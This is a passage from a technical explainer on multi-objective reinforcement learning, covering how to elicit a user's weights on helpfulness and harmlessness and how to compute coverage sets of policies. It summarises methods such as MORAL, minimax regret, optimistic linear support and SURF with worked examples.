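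Shao and colleagues suggest that a chatbot's do-nothing policy would be to give no answer. But an assistant that never answers does no harm, so it is closer to B than to a policy worth (0, 0). The example therefore needs an artificial do-nothing policy that scores zero on both objectives, perhaps by giving useless and harmful replies.

The table shows the user's answers. The last column gives the weights on helpfulness consistent with all the answers so far, allowing for differences too small to notice.

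| Option compared with B | Its worth to the user (B is worth 0.30) | Answer | Possible weights on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | A | 0.505 to 1 |
| A with probability 1/2 | 0.35 | Diluted A | 0.673 to 1 |
| A with probability 1/4 | 0.175 | B | 0.673 to 0.792 |
| A with probability 3/8 | 0.263 | B | 0.673 to 0.720 |
| A with probability 7/16 | 0.306 | Cannot tell | 0.689 to 0.703 |

The search gives a ratio of 7/16, or 0.4375, compared with a true ratio of 0.3/0.7, or about 0.429. Solving 1 − w = 0.4375w gives an estimated weight on helpfulness of 1/1.4375, or about 0.70. The published procedure would take three more questions, because it starts at a ratio of 2k, which is 4 here, and works down through 2 and 1. Those questions are unnecessary here because the user has already said that A is better than B.

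### What the algorithm guarantees

Let ε be the largest difference in value that the user fails to notice. Shao and colleagues prove that the algorithm needs O(k log(k/ε)) comparisons, meaning at most a constant multiple of k log(k/ε). The factor of k comes from measuring up to k − 1 ratios, and the logarithm comes from the repeated halving. A user who can notice differences ten times smaller answers only three or four more questions per ratio. The bound is close to the minimum that Zilberstein and colleagues derived, although their ε is the error in the weights.

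The guarantee on the quality of the result is much weaker. If d is the number of policies in the spanning set, the policy that the algorithm returns is worse for the user than the best one by at most

O((√k + 1)^(d + 14/3) ε^(1/3))

Because of the cube root, ε has to be eight times smaller to halve this bound. The other factor grows exponentially with d and exceeds a billion with ten objectives and ten policies. Shao and colleagues also analyze a version that ignores directions in which no policy can earn much, which replaces that factor with k^(13/6), or about 150 for ten objectives. This version requires the developers to choose a cutoff that depends on ε. They can estimate ε by asking the user to compare the benchmark with slightly diluted copies of itself.

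These bounds cover the worst case, and the authors do not know whether the cube root is necessary. In the example the loss is zero, because A is the best policy under both the true and the estimated weights.

The proof assumes that the developers know the environment, since they have to compute optimal policies and value vectors before asking the user anything. If they don't know it, they can learn a model of it first, which adds another source of error. The number of optimal policies they compute for one user grows with k². They can reuse most of this work for other users, because only the choice of benchmark depends on the user's answers, and there are at most k possible benchmarks.

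The algorithm also assumes that preferences are linear, and it may give no warning if they are not. The earlier user, who heavily penalizes any average helpfulness below 0.8, is best served by an even mixture of A and C. This user prefers A to B, and still prefers A when the assistant follows it only one time in eight, because B provides no help. The search would end at a ratio of about 0.1 and a weight of about 0.91 on helpfulness, and the developers would deploy A instead of the mixture. A linear user with w = 0.91 would have given the same answers, so the developers could not detect the mistake from the answers.

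Dropping the assumption altogether can make the amount of communication needed grow exponentially with the number of objectives. Zilberstein and colleagues prove this for the problem of finding the outcome with the highest total utility for just two people, whose preferences can take any form as long as improving an objective never makes an outcome worse.

The last major assumption is that answers are consistent, and that "cannot tell" means the policies are nearly equal in value rather than impossible to compare. Suppose the user mistakenly says once that B is better than a diluted A, meaning A played with probability 1/2, although the diluted A is worth 0.05 more. The search will then consider only ratios above 1/2, while the true ratio is 0.43. The user correctly prefers the diluted A from then on, so the guesses fall toward 1/2 and the search, as published, never stops. In terms of cuts,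 the mistaken answer implies that w is below 0.66. After five more answers, the correct ones imply that w is above 0.666, so no possible weights remain.

*Preference Elicitation for Multi-objective Combinatorial Optimization with Active Learning and Maximum Likelihood* (2025) makes the same objection to polyhedral methods in general. Zilberstein and colleagues address it by allowing a margin of error δ, so that an answer shows only that the preferred option is at most δ worse than the other. With a margin of 0.05, the mistaken answer would imply that w is at most 0.70, a range that just includes the true weight. However, the margin also makes correct answers rule out less. In their simulations, a method that finds each weight by binary search lost the most accuracy as the answers became noisier.

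### Showing a policy to a person

Few people could judge a policy by reading what it does in every state. Single runs are easier to understand but can mislead. If one policy produces either very good or very bad runs and another is always mediocre, we learn little about which policy the user would prefer from comparing one run of each.

Shao and colleagues instead show the user a few runs, or trajectories, each with a probability. In their commuting example, driving takes 40 minutes 90 percent of the time and three hours the other 10 percent, when there is an accident, while the subway always takes an hour. The user can see both the risk and the average, which is 54 minutes for driving.

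For k objectives, a weighted average of k + 1 trajectories is always enough to match the policy's value vector exactly. This follows from Carathéodory's theorem, because the value vector is a weighted average of the results of all the trajectories the policy can produce. The algorithm takes any k + 2 trajectories and shifts probability among them, without changing the average, until one has a probability of zero. It then drops that trajectory and repeats. A policy can have too many possible trajectories to list, so the algorithm starts with trajectories that are one step long, extends them one step at a time, and reduces the set to k + 1 after each extension.

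A random sample of runs would be simpler, but it would probably leave out rare events. Shao and colleagues point out that someone who cares only about crashes might never see one and would have nothing to base a choice on.

The method preserves averages but can hide how much results vary. Suppose an assistant's conversations score (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) with equal probability. The average is (0.5, 0.5), and an even mix of (1, 0) and (0, 1) has the same average. The user might see only those two conversations and not learn that a quarter of all conversations fail on both objectives. This could mislead a user who judges each conversation rather than the average.

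### Stopping before the weights are known

The search in the example could have stopped after two questions. A is the best policy for every weight above 0.6, and the second answer had already shown that the weight was above 0.67. The remaining three answers made the estimate more precise but could not have changed the choice of policy.

One answer would have been enough if the developers had first asked this user to choose between A and C. A is worth 0.7 to the user and C is worth 0.6, so the user would have picked A, which implies that w is above 0.6. A user who picked C would need only one more question, between C and B. This shorter search requires the developers to train C before asking, while the longer search requires only A and B.

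Regret gives a general way to decide when to stop. A policy's regret is the difference between its value and that of the best policy for the user's weights. The developers do not know those weights, so they consider the worst case. If W is the set of weights still possible, the maximum regret of a policy π is

max over w in W and policies π′ of w · (V(π′) − V(π))

The minimax regret policy makes this maximum as small as possible. *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies* (Regan and Boutilier, 2010) treats the reward for each action in each state as uncertain. Unknown weights on known rewards are a special case of this.

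Before the developers ask any questions, A and B each have a maximum regret of 1, because the user might care only about the other objective. C has the lowest maximum regret, 0.4, which occurs if the user cares only about helpfulness and would prefer A, or only about harmlessness and would prefer B. It is therefore natural to ask the user to compare C, the current choice, with A or B. If the developers ask about A, this user's answer reduces the regret of choosing A to zero.

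Regan and Boutilier turn this into a loop in *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs*. The developers first choose a tolerance. At each step they compute the minimax regret policy, and if its maximum regret is below the tolerance, they stop and return it. Otherwise, they ask a question based on the current solution and use the answer to shrink W. Suppose the assistant's developers set the tolerance at 0.1 and happen to compare A with B first. The answer leaves weights from 0.505 to 1, where A's maximum regret is 0.095, so they can stop after one question. They have shown that no other policy can be better than A by more than 0.095, but not that A is the best policy.

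Computing minimax regret is NP-hard in general. Regan and Boutilier speed it up by considering only rivals that are optimal for some reward that is still possible. They call these policies nondominated, which in their usage excludes unsupported policies such as D. For weighted objectives, these policies form a convex coverage set for the remaining weights, and the algorithm can remove some of them as it receives answers.

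The number of such policies depends mainly on how many unknown numbers define the reward. In random test problems with 64 states, the average was about 2 policies for two unknowns, 10 for four, 760 for six and over 6,000 for eight. A well-chosen subset can be enough. On problems with 256 states and six unknowns, 500 policies gave the minimax regret to within 2 percent, and each calculation took less than half a second, fast enough to run between questions.

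The developers can also test a single candidate without mapping the whole front. A policy's value is linear in the weights, and the best achievable value is convex in them. Regret is the best achievable value minus the policy's value, so it is also convex, and its maximum over W is at a corner. After the second answer in the table, W runs from 0.673 to 1. The developers can run ordinary optimization once at each end, and if no policy is better than A at either end, A is best everywhere in between. They can use this test to decide when to stop asking, but it requires an extra training run for each corner, and W can have many corners when there are more objectives.

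A choice can have low regret and still differ greatly from the best one. If w is 0.599, choosing A instead of C gives a regret of only 0.001 but gives up all of C's harmlessness. A user with linear preferences would hardly mind, but if the preferences are not quite linear, or the scores leave out something important, the choice could be a serious mistake.

If the search stops early, the answers may not be enough to choose among policies developed later. Zilberstein and colleagues wanted weights for allocating donor hearts, where the achievable outcomes change with the supply of donors and with medical practice. They therefore asked people to compare hypothetical outcomes, even ones that current policies might not achieve, and continued until they had close estimates of the weights. This took about 40 comparisons per person for six objectives. Suppose the assistant's developers later train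 a new policy E that scores (0.8, 0.55), which is better than A for any weight below about 0.73. If they had asked only about A and C, they would know only that w is above 0.6 and would have to go back to the user. If they had finished the longer search, they would know that w is between 0.689 and 0.703 and could switch to E without asking more questions.

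## How many questions the experiments needed

In experiments, 10 to 40 answers have often been enough to find useful weights for a handful of objectives, while learning a reward from scratch usually takes hundreds or thousands. Fewer answers are needed partly because the objectives are known in advance, which leaves only a few weights to learn, and partly because the questions are chosen well. An early experiment reported a fortyfold difference, but it changed both of these factors at once, along with others.

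### Twenty-five answers against a thousand

*MORAL* (Peschl, Oliehoek and colleagues, 2022) starts from demonstrations, which are recordings of someone doing the task. It uses inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from behavior, to find one reward for each demonstrator. These rewards become the objectives, along with any reward the developers write themselves.

The second stage keeps a probability distribution over the weights, which starts out uniform. After each answer, the algorithm multiplies the probability of each possible weighting by the chance, under the Bradley-Terry model, that a user with those weights would have given that answer. It then trains the policy for a while on the weighted sum given by the average weights and asks the next question. A mistaken answer makes the true weights less probable but does not exclude them, as it would if the algorithm discarded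 every weighting inconsistent with an answer. The developers train only one policy throughout.

The algorithm picks the pair of runs whose answer is guaranteed to remove the most probability. Let p be the chance that the user prefers the first run, averaged over the current distribution. If the user prefers it, the update removes 1 − p of the probability, and otherwise it removes p. The pair's score is the smaller of these two amounts, so the highest possible score is 0.5. For the four-policy assistant, if all values of w are equally likely and the user makes no mistakes, A against B scores 0.5 and A against C scores 0.4. The algorithm would therefore ask about A and B, although only the question about A and C could settle the choice of policy with one answer. Two identical runs would also score 0.5, even though comparing them reveals nothing.

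Peschl and colleagues tested the method in Emergency, a simulated six-by-six grid with six lost people and a fire extinguisher. The program has 75 steps, and earns a reward for each one it spends at the extinguisher. The developers supplied this reward, and the method learned a second one, for rescuing people, from 50 demonstrations. A simulated user preferred whichever run saved more people, and broke ties by time at the extinguisher. As a baseline, the researchers used Christiano and colleagues' method to train a single reward model from comparisons alone.

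| | MORAL | Single reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 25 | 1,000 |
| Demonstrations | 50 | None |
| Fire-fighting reward | Supplied | Learned from answers |
| People saved, out of 6 | 5.76 ± 0.13 | 5.62 ± 0.17 |
| Fire-fighting score | 40.1 ± 2.9 | 12.3 ± 3.0 |

The fire-fighting score appears to count steps at the extinguisher. With only 10 answers, MORAL consistently saved everyone but spent less time on the fire.

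The two methods did about equally well at saving people. MORAL's whole advantage was in fire-fighting, the objective whose reward the developers had given it. The single reward model could learn about fire only from pairs of runs that saved the same number of people. The researchers supplied 1,000 answers, but that method may have needed fewer. The fortyfold difference therefore combines the effects of demonstrations, a ready-made reward, known objectives and well-chosen questions, and the experiment cannot separate them.

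A second environment, Delivery, is a larger grid where the program can deliver packages, help people and clean tiles, and should avoid stepping on vases. One set of demonstrations showed helping and the other showed cleaning, and both avoided vases. Simulated users wanted the three activities in a fixed ratio, such as three deliveries to one person helped and one tile cleaned. After 25 answers, most of the trained policies came close to the requested ratio.

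The researchers also simulated a hostile user who always preferred the run with more broken vases. The program broke fewer vases as training went on, because both learned rewards discouraged breaking them and no non-negative weighting could reverse that. Fixing the objectives in advance reduces the number of questions needed by ruling out most possible rewards. This protects against a hostile user, but it also prevents an honest user from asking for anything the objectives leave out.

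### What choosing the questions saves

To isolate the effect of how questions are chosen, Peschl and colleagues replaced MORAL's questions in Delivery with randomly chosen pairs. The policies matched the requested ratios better as the number of answers to MORAL's own questions grew. They improved much less with random questions, and the match was worse after 50 answers than after 25. The researchers suspect that random pairs seldom show a conflict between objectives because all the pairs come from the program's recent runs, which tend to resemble each other.

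They also replaced some of the 50 answers with coin tosses. Replacing 10 percent of them made the match much worse, and further noise added less damage. Replacing 30 percent makes about 15 percent of the answers wrong, since half of the coin tosses agree with the user by chance. Even then, well-chosen questions did slightly better than random questions with perfect answers.

Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, measured a similar reduction in questions for language models. Their method chooses the pair of responses for which its prediction is most uncertain. With 15 answers, it predicted users' preferences as well as was possible with more than 40 answers to random questions.

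Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, avoid the problem with identical runs by choosing the question with the highest information gain. This gain is the uncertainty about the answer minus the uncertainty that would remain if the weights were known. For two identical runs, the two uncertainties are equal, so the gain is zero.

Their experiment is unusual in varying two kinds of help separately with real people. Twelve participants taught a simulated robot arm to carry coffee, answering ten comparisons for each of two tasks. Earlier demonstrations had neglected one objective, such as keeping the mug away from a laptop. In half of the conditions, the robot's starting belief treated the weight on that objective as unknown. Separately, in half of the conditions, the robot told participants which objective it was unsure about. Each kind of help significantly improved the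 learned reward, and each helped more when the other was present. However, the starting belief also affects which questions the robot asks, so its measured benefit combines the effects of prior knowledge and question choice.

In simulations with one neglected objective, the explanations, which direct attention to one objective, helped at first, but performance then declined as more answers came in. Answers that concern only the distance to the laptop don't show how much that distance matters compared with keeping the mug upright. One participant was similarly unsure how much priority to give the named objective over the others.

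Well-chosen questions can also lose their advantage. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, simulated people who changed their minds partway through, followed rules that no weighted sum can represent, or gave noisy answers. When users weighed ten features and changed their weights after 20 or 30 comparisons, well-chosen questions often did no better than random ones, and sometimes worse. The algorithm had been choosing questions based on answers that no longer applied. With five features, the better of two question-choosing methods usually recovered. That method also coped with random errors in individual answers, but had little advantage over random questions when the user's weights varied substantially from one question to the next.

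### What knowing the objectives saves

To measure the other reduction in questions, Shenfeld and colleagues compared their method with training a separate reward model for each user. Their method first learns a small set of base reward functions from many people's comparisons. It then models a new user's reward as a weighted sum of these functions, so it only has to learn the weights. The separate models needed about 25 times as many answers from each user to do equally well.

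Training the base functions requires answers from other users. One dataset contains 100 judgments from each of 84 users, all simulated by a language model. The approach is therefore worthwhile when many new users can share the same functions. Using more functions also means learning more weights. With 40 answers per user, the researchers found little benefit from using more than six functions.

They then recruited 28 volunteers to choose between two responses to each of 30 prompts. Each volunteer's first 15 choices set their weights. In the last 15, volunteers preferred the personalized response to the standard response from OpenAI's GPT-4o 67 percent of the time (95 percent confidence interval, 57 to 77 percent). This is good evidence that 15 real answers can be useful, but they did not test whether another method could have used those answers better.

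Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Coefficients*, did make that kind of comparison, with simulated users. They trained one language model for each of 16 to 29 known rewards, estimated a user's weights from answers to comparison questions, and averaged the models' parameters using those weights. The resulting weighted model takes the place of a weight-conditioned policy, which receives the weights as an input. They compared it with direct preference optimization (DPO), which used the same answers to fine-tune a model for each user without a list of objectives. The table shows how often the user preferred the weighted model, excluding ties.

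| Task and number of rewards | Against equal weights, 100 answers | Against DPO, 100 answers | Against DPO, 500 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiology summaries, 29 | 91.7% | 37.9% | 57.6% |
| Image captions, 21 | 77.1% | 7.9% | 16.0% |
| Stories, 16 | 64.3% | 36.1% | 49.0% |

Learning the weights was clearly better than leaving them equal, and it helped with as few as 10 answers. But DPO did better than learning the weights in four of the six comparisons and about equally well in a fifth. DPO's lead was larger with 100 answers than with 500, which is surprising because knowing the objectives should help most when answers are scarce.

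Part of the reason may be that the method starts by assuming all weights are about equal. A version without this assumption won most of its comparisons with the standard one. In image captioning, however, the standard version won 45 percent of the time against that version and only 8 percent against DPO, so the assumption cannot explain most of the gap with DPO. The gap may also exist because some simulated users had preferences that the known rewards did not cover, or because averaging parameters does not produce the intended trade-off. But DPO requires a new training run for every user.

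Liu, Kong and Zhang, in *Efficient Preference Alignment via Pareto Exploration*, a two-page abstract from the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), make retraining more efficient instead. A language model writes several human-readable sub-rewards, and the system fits their weights to human comparisons. Training starts from the best policy for equal weights. When the weights change, each update combines a direction that improves the new weighted sum with one that runs along the Pareto front. The second direction keeps the policy close to the front as it moves toward the preferred trade-off.

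On two simulated robot tasks, opening a window and unlocking a door, the method learned faster than a system whose rewards came from a language model alone, and did nearly as well as rewards written by experts. On a harder task, opening a cabinet, it did better than the expert rewards. These results show faster and steadier training, but not that the method needed fewer questions, because the abstract doesn't include a count of human answers and measures success by how often the robot completes the task rather than how well it matches someone's trade-off.

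### Choosing from a finished set

Postponing the choice does not eliminate questions, since someone still has to find the policy they want among those available. Zintgraf, Roijers and colleagues (2018), in *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making*, studied this step. They modeled the user's utility with a Gaussian process, which gives an estimate and a degree of uncertainty for every value vector and does not require preferences to be linear. After each answer, the system presents the option with the largest expected improvement on the best one so far. The researchers compared three main types of question:

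- **Pairwise:** the user compares the new option with the current favorite.
- **Ranking:** the user inserts the new option into an ordered list of all the earlier ones.
- **Clustering:** the user picks a favorite and sorts the rest into groups, such as good and bad.

With simulated users and five objectives, ranking generally led to the best choices and pairwise questions to the worst. But counting questions favors ranking, because finding the right place in a list of ten options can take three or four comparisons. The system also did better if it began by assuming that the user's utility was linear, a sum with equal weights. Dropping this assumption after five questions worked well, but keeping it throughout eventually gave worse results than never making it, because the simulated users' preferences were non-linear.

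The researchers then collected 50 responses from online workers, who chose among job offers that differed in salary, days of working from home and length of probation. In one minute, participants answered about 15 pairwise questions or 8 to 10 ranking or clustering questions, and all three types led to similarly good choices. Ranking's advantage in the simulations disappeared when time was limited, but participants still liked ranking best and clustering least.

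In a final test, two traffic experts from the city of Amsterdam chose settings for the signals in one of its busiest areas. A simulator had scored 256 settings on 11 objectives, mostly delays and queues for different kinds of traffic, and 75 settings were undominated. Each expert answered both types of question, stopping when satisfied. They stopped after 22 and 20 pairwise questions, and after 8 and 12 ranking questions. Comparing each undominated setting with the best so far would have taken 74 pairwise questions. The experts chose the same setting with ranking questions but different settings with pairwise questions, so at least one expert's choice depended on the type of question. The experts' true utilities are unknown, so it is unclear which choice was better.

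### Whose answers the experiments used

Most of these numbers come from simulated users, who are more consistent than people. The user in Emergency applied the same rule every time. Shen and colleagues had a language model judge every pair of responses twice, once in each order, and kept only clear preferences that were the same both times. Their budget of 100 answers counts only the judgments they kept, so a developer would have to ask more than 100 questions to get 100 usable answers.

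*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) measured how consistently people answer repeated questions. The study asked 404 participants to choose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, in three to five sessions of 60 comparisons each. Six comparisons appeared twice in every session, in varying layouts. On average, participants departed from their usual answer 6 to 20 percent of the time, depending on the comparison. They were most consistent when seven of the eight features favored the same patient, and less consistent when the features were evenly divided.

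Well-chosen questions are often these difficult ones, because an answer is most informative when the options are close in value or conflict on several objectives. The coin tosses in Delivery affected easy and difficult questions equally, so they may understate the problem. The kidney study also found that models fitted to one person's answers in different sessions agreed less the further apart the sessions were. Some of this may be because people changed their minds, which asking more questions in the first session would not have fixed.

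Studies with human participants often assign people their preferences. Zintgraf and colleagues gave the online workers a description of a job seeker to imitate, and Merker and colleagues told participants what the robot should achieve. *CRED* (2026), where participants answered six comparisons per task, specified which routes a robot should avoid. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gave participants a measure to judge by and a rule for breaking ties. Assigned preferences let researchers check the learned weights against the right answer. These studies test whether people can apply a given trade-off, but not whether they have a stable one of their own. The volunteers in the GPT-4o study and the Amsterdam experts used their own preferences.

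One partial remedy is to base the simulated user on real people's answers. *DAPPER* (2025) asked five people 105 questions each about a walking robot, with "can't decide" as an option. It used their answers to set how different two behaviors must be before its simulated user can choose between them.

### The missing comparison

None of these experiments gives both approaches the same number of answers. Peschl and colleagues compared two ways of learning a preference before or during training. Shen and colleagues compared learned weights with direct fine-tuning. Zintgraf and colleagues compared types of question for an existing set. In evolutionary optimization, which improves a population of candidate solutions over many generations, *Interactive Evolutionary Multi-Objective Optimization via Learning-to-Rank* (2022) cites studies that report a benefit from asking during the search rather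 than choosing from a finished front. The reported benefit is better success at finding the solutions a person wants, not a reduction in the number of answers needed.

A fair comparison would also have to count the answers used to learn the objectives. If developers already have a reward for each objective, they can compute the whole front without asking anyone. Otherwise, learning the whole front before choosing a weighting can take many answers. The method in *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recovers the front from comparisons that a teacher answers under many different stated weightings, and its proof assumes that the teacher always answers correctly.

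Emergency would be a convenient place for the test because Peschl and colleagues had already computed a convex coverage set there, to check how close MORAL's policies came to it. They did not have the simulated user choose from that set. With 25 error-free answers, a user could find the best of 26 policies by comparing each new one with the current favorite. The test would have to show several runs of each policy and report the extra training needed for up to 26 policies instead of one.

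## Learning policies for every weighting

Developers who want to choose the weights later need a convex coverage set, which for the assistant means A, B and C. These three were easy to pick out of a table of four policies, but a real task has no such table. Developers instead have a training algorithm that returns a best policy for any given weighting, and they must decide which weightings to try and when they have tried enough.

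### Adding one policy at a time

A standard method for this is optimistic linear support, which repeatedly runs an ordinary single-objective algorithm with different weights. Mossalam, Assael and colleagues (2016) therefore call it an outer loop in *Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The table shows what happens if the assistant's developers use it.

| Run | Weight on helpfulness | Best policy | Its score | Best score available before the run | Ties still to test |
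|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | A | 1 | None | None |
| 2 | 0 | B | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 | C | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 and 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.4 | B or C | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 0.6 | A or C | 0.6 | 0.6 | None |

The first two runs each put all the weight on a different objective and return A and B. A scores w and B scores 1 − w, so a user who can choose between them gets the larger score. That score is lowest at w = 0.5, where both policies score 0.5. The developers train there next and find C, which scores 0.6. C ties with B at w = 0.4 and with A at w = 0.6. Training at those two weightings finds nothing that scores above 0.6, so the search ends without finding D.

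Researchers use the term "corner weights" for the weightings where members of the set tie for the best score, because a graph of the best available score against w bends there. If training cannot improve on the set at any corner weight, it cannot improve on it at any other weighting, for the same reason that testing both ends of a range of weights was enough to show that A was best throughout. *Demonstration Guided Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites this result as a theorem that Roijers proved in 2016.

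The method is "optimistic" because it first tests the corner where a new policy could improve the score most. The best achievable score is convex in the weights, so between two weightings that the developers have already solved, it cannot rise above the straight line joining the two results. After the third run, that line goes from 1 at w = 0 to 0.6 at w = 0.5, and passes through 0.68 at w = 0.4. The set already offers 0.6 there, so a new policy could add at most 0.08. The same is true at w = 0.6. The program keeps the untested corners in a queue and deletes any that a new policy makes obsolete, as *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (2025) describes. Developers who can accept a loss of 0.08 could stop after three runs.

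The search always ends if each run finds a true optimum. *Sample-Efficient Multi-Objective Learning via Generalized Policy Improvement Prioritization* (2023) proves this for a related method, using the fact that a finite task has finitely many deterministic policies and therefore finitely many corners. With two objectives, finding N policies takes 2N − 1 runs if N is at least 2. N runs find the policies, and the other N − 1 check the weightings where neighboring policies tie.

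Developers lose this assurance with neural networks. Mossalam and colleagues point out that no one can bound how far deep reinforcement learning falls short of the optimum. If a run at w = 0.4 finds nothing new, the set may be complete, or training may have missed a better policy. The runs also take a lot of computation, although developers can reuse what earlier runs learned. Roijers and colleagues report that this greatly reduces the samples needed when a new weighting is similar to one already tried.

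### Computing all the policies together

Barrett and Narayanan's convex hull value iteration (2008) finds the optimal policies for every weighting in a single computation. It extends value iteration, a standard way to solve a task whose transition probabilities are known. Ordinary value iteration gives each state a number, its value, and repeatedly recalculates it from the immediate reward and the discounted values of the possible next states, assuming the best action.

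The convex hull version of value iteration gives each state a set of value vectors instead of a single number. *Convex Hull Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2020) defines the arithmetic for these sets. To add two sets, the program adds every vector in one to every vector in the other. To multiply or shift a set, it multiplies or shifts each vector. Where ordinary value iteration keeps the highest number, the program keeps every vector that is best for some weighting.

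Suppose an action leads to one of two states with equal probability. From the first state, the program can then earn (1, 0) or (0, 1). From the second, it can earn either of those or (0.6, 0.6). Averaging each option from the first state with each option from the second gives six combinations. Two of them are (0.5, 0.5), which is never best, so the program drops both. The other four are (1, 0), (0.8, 0.3), (0.3, 0.8) and (0, 1), and each is best for some weights. The program multiplies these four by the discount factor, adds the action's immediate reward, and compares the results with the sets for the other actions.

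Dropping useless vectors early is essential because the number of combinations grows quickly. If an action could lead to ten states with three vectors each, there would be 3¹⁰, or 59,049, combinations. Roijers and colleagues describe versions that learn from experience when the transition probabilities are unknown, including one that works from historical data.

For large tasks, developers can train a single neural network that takes the weights as an input. Yang, Sun and Narasimhan (2019) trained such a network to estimate the value vector of each action under any weights. Under their update rule, the envelope update, the network can revise its estimate for one weighting using the best continuation it has learned for any other, judged by the current weights. A network that has discovered C while training at w = 0.5 can use it at w = 0.55 without rediscovering it.

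This replaces a list of policies with one weight-conditioned policy, but gives no way to check whether that policy is good for every weighting. Li and colleagues also object that such methods must still update the network for each weighting they visit, which becomes impractical as the number of objectives grows.

### Walking from corner to corner

Li and colleagues avoid searching through weightings by moving between neighboring corners of the front, whose policies almost always differ at just one state. Their method needs the transition probabilities and has four steps:

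1. Solve the task once, for any weights that are all positive. The result is one corner of the front.
2. Evaluate every policy that changes one action in one state. With S states and A actions, there are S(A − 1) of these. Discard any that another one dominates.
3. Draw the smallest convex shape that contains the corner and the remaining points, and find the edges and flat faces that meet at the corner.
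4. Keep the edges and faces that belong to the Pareto front, and repeat from step 2 at each new corner they lead to.

An edge or face belongs to the front if some weighting with only positive weights is perpendicular to it. To apply this test to the assistant, we treat it as a task with one state and four actions. Solving at w = 0.5 gives C, and changing the action gives A, B and D. The edges from C lead to A and B, and D lies inside the shape. The edge to A is perpendicular to the weights (0.6, 0.4) and the edge to B to (0.4, 0.6), so both belong to the front. These are the corner weights from the earlier search. The only other edge, between A and B, does not belong because its outward direction is (−1, −1). The developers find the whole front with one optimization and three evaluations.

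Li and colleagues show that the method is reliable by proving that single-action changes reveal every edge and face at a corner. They also prove that no corner on the front is isolated unless it is the only one, so the walk does not get stuck.

With two objectives, joining neighboring corners with straight lines gives the whole front. Constructing the front from its corners is harder with three or more objectives. Li and colleagues give an example with four states and three actions in which one corner belongs to an edge of the front but to none of its flat faces. Their method finds such edges, unlike optimistic linear support, which finds only corners.

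In tests with four objectives and either five or eight states, the walk's running time stayed manageable as the number of actions grew, while optimistic linear support's running time rose steeply. An evaluation takes much less computation than an optimization, but the number of evaluations per corner grows with the number of states. Eight states and seven actions require 48 evaluations per corner, and a language model would require impossibly many because every partial text is a different state. Li and colleagues also warn that if developers have to estimate the transition probabilities, errors could make the computed front differ from the true one.

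### How large the set can grow

A task with S states and A actions has A^S deterministic policies, so eight states and seven actions give 5,764,801. In principle, this number is the only general limit on the size of a coverage set, but most coverage sets are far smaller.

To see why, suppose there are two objectives and that actions earn rewards but do not affect which state comes next. In each state, every action's score is a straight line in w, so the best action changes at most A − 1 times as w rises from 0 to 1. Across all S states, there are at most S(A − 1) changes, so S(A − 1) + 1 policies are enough. With eight states and seven actions, that is 49 policies. This limit can fail when actions affect later states, because the value of an action then also depends on what the policy does next.

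Adding objectives usually enlarges the set much more. With three objectives, the possible weights form a triangle, and policies tie along lines that cross it. These lines can divide the triangle into many more regions than the same number of points would make on a single line. Regan and Boutilier found such steep growth in their random test problems.

Developers can keep the set small by accepting some loss. If both scores lie between 0 and 1, a policy that is best for one weighting loses at most 2δ at a weighting where w differs by δ. Eleven runs, at w = 0, 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1, therefore guarantee every user a policy within 0.1 of their best. But a grid with the same steps has 66 weightings for three objectives and 92,378 for ten. Optimistic linear support avoids most of these runs by testing only weightings where the current set could still be improved.

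### Why even weights give uneven choices

An evenly spaced grid of weights is also a poor way to produce options for someone who wants to see them before choosing. The eleven runs above would give the assistant's developers only A, B and C, and most would repeat A or B. Lu, Herman and Yu's bonus for randomness gives a different policy for every weighting, but the results are still unevenly spaced. With a bonus strength of 0.1, raising w from 0.5 to 0.6 moves the policy along a fifth of the curve of possible results, while raising it from 0.9 to 1 moves it along less than a fiftieth.

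*SURF* (Jiang, Huang and Chen, 2026) explains this by how fast the value vector moves along the front as w increases. Adding up the distance covered gives a function Φ(w), the fraction of the front between the w = 0 end and the point for w. To get N + 1 evenly spaced policies, we need the weights at which Φ equals 0, 1/N, 2/N and so on up to 1.

The table applies this to five policies for the assistant, with the same bonus. It gives distances measured in the two original scores and lists helpfulness before harmlessness.

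| Even weights | Resulting scores | Adjusted weights | Resulting scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.03, 0.97) | 0 | (0.03, 0.97) |
| 0.25 | (0.15, 0.89) | 0.38 | (0.30, 0.77) |
| 0.50 | (0.50, 0.60) | 0.53 | (0.56, 0.54) |
| 0.75 | (0.91, 0.13) | 0.66 | (0.80, 0.27) |
| 1 | (0.99, 0.01) | 1 | (0.99, 0.01) |

With even weights, the longest gap between neighboring policies is about four times the shortest, and no policy has a helpfulness between 0.50 and 0.91. Adjusting the weights makes the gaps nearly equal.

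The developers do not know Φ until they have trained some policies, so SURF estimates it during training. It starts with even weights, trains each policy for a while, and measures the distances between the value vectors of neighboring policies. It uses these distances to estimate Φ, blends this estimate with the previous one to smooth out noise, and uses the result to set new weights. Each policy then continues training with its new weight.

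Jiang and colleagues prove that the error shrinks by a constant proportion each round, down to a floor proportional to 1/N². The proof covers two objectives and requires a smooth front with a single best policy for each weighting. A penalty for departing from a reference policy, which is common in language model training, helps meet these requirements by rounding off the front's corners, as the bonus for randomness does.

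All the methods that optimize policies received the same amount of training. In Deep Sea Treasure, a standard test that trades the value of treasure against travel time, the longest gap between SURF's policies was 1.5 times the shortest. The ratio was 17 for even weights and 27 for optimistic linear support. SURF's policies were also closer to the true front. A method that averages the parameters of trained models had the most even spacing, but its policies were not on the front, so even spacing alone doesn't show that a method succeeded. In Fishwood, where a program divides its time between fishing and collecting wood, all the methods came about equally close to the front, and SURF improved only the spacing.

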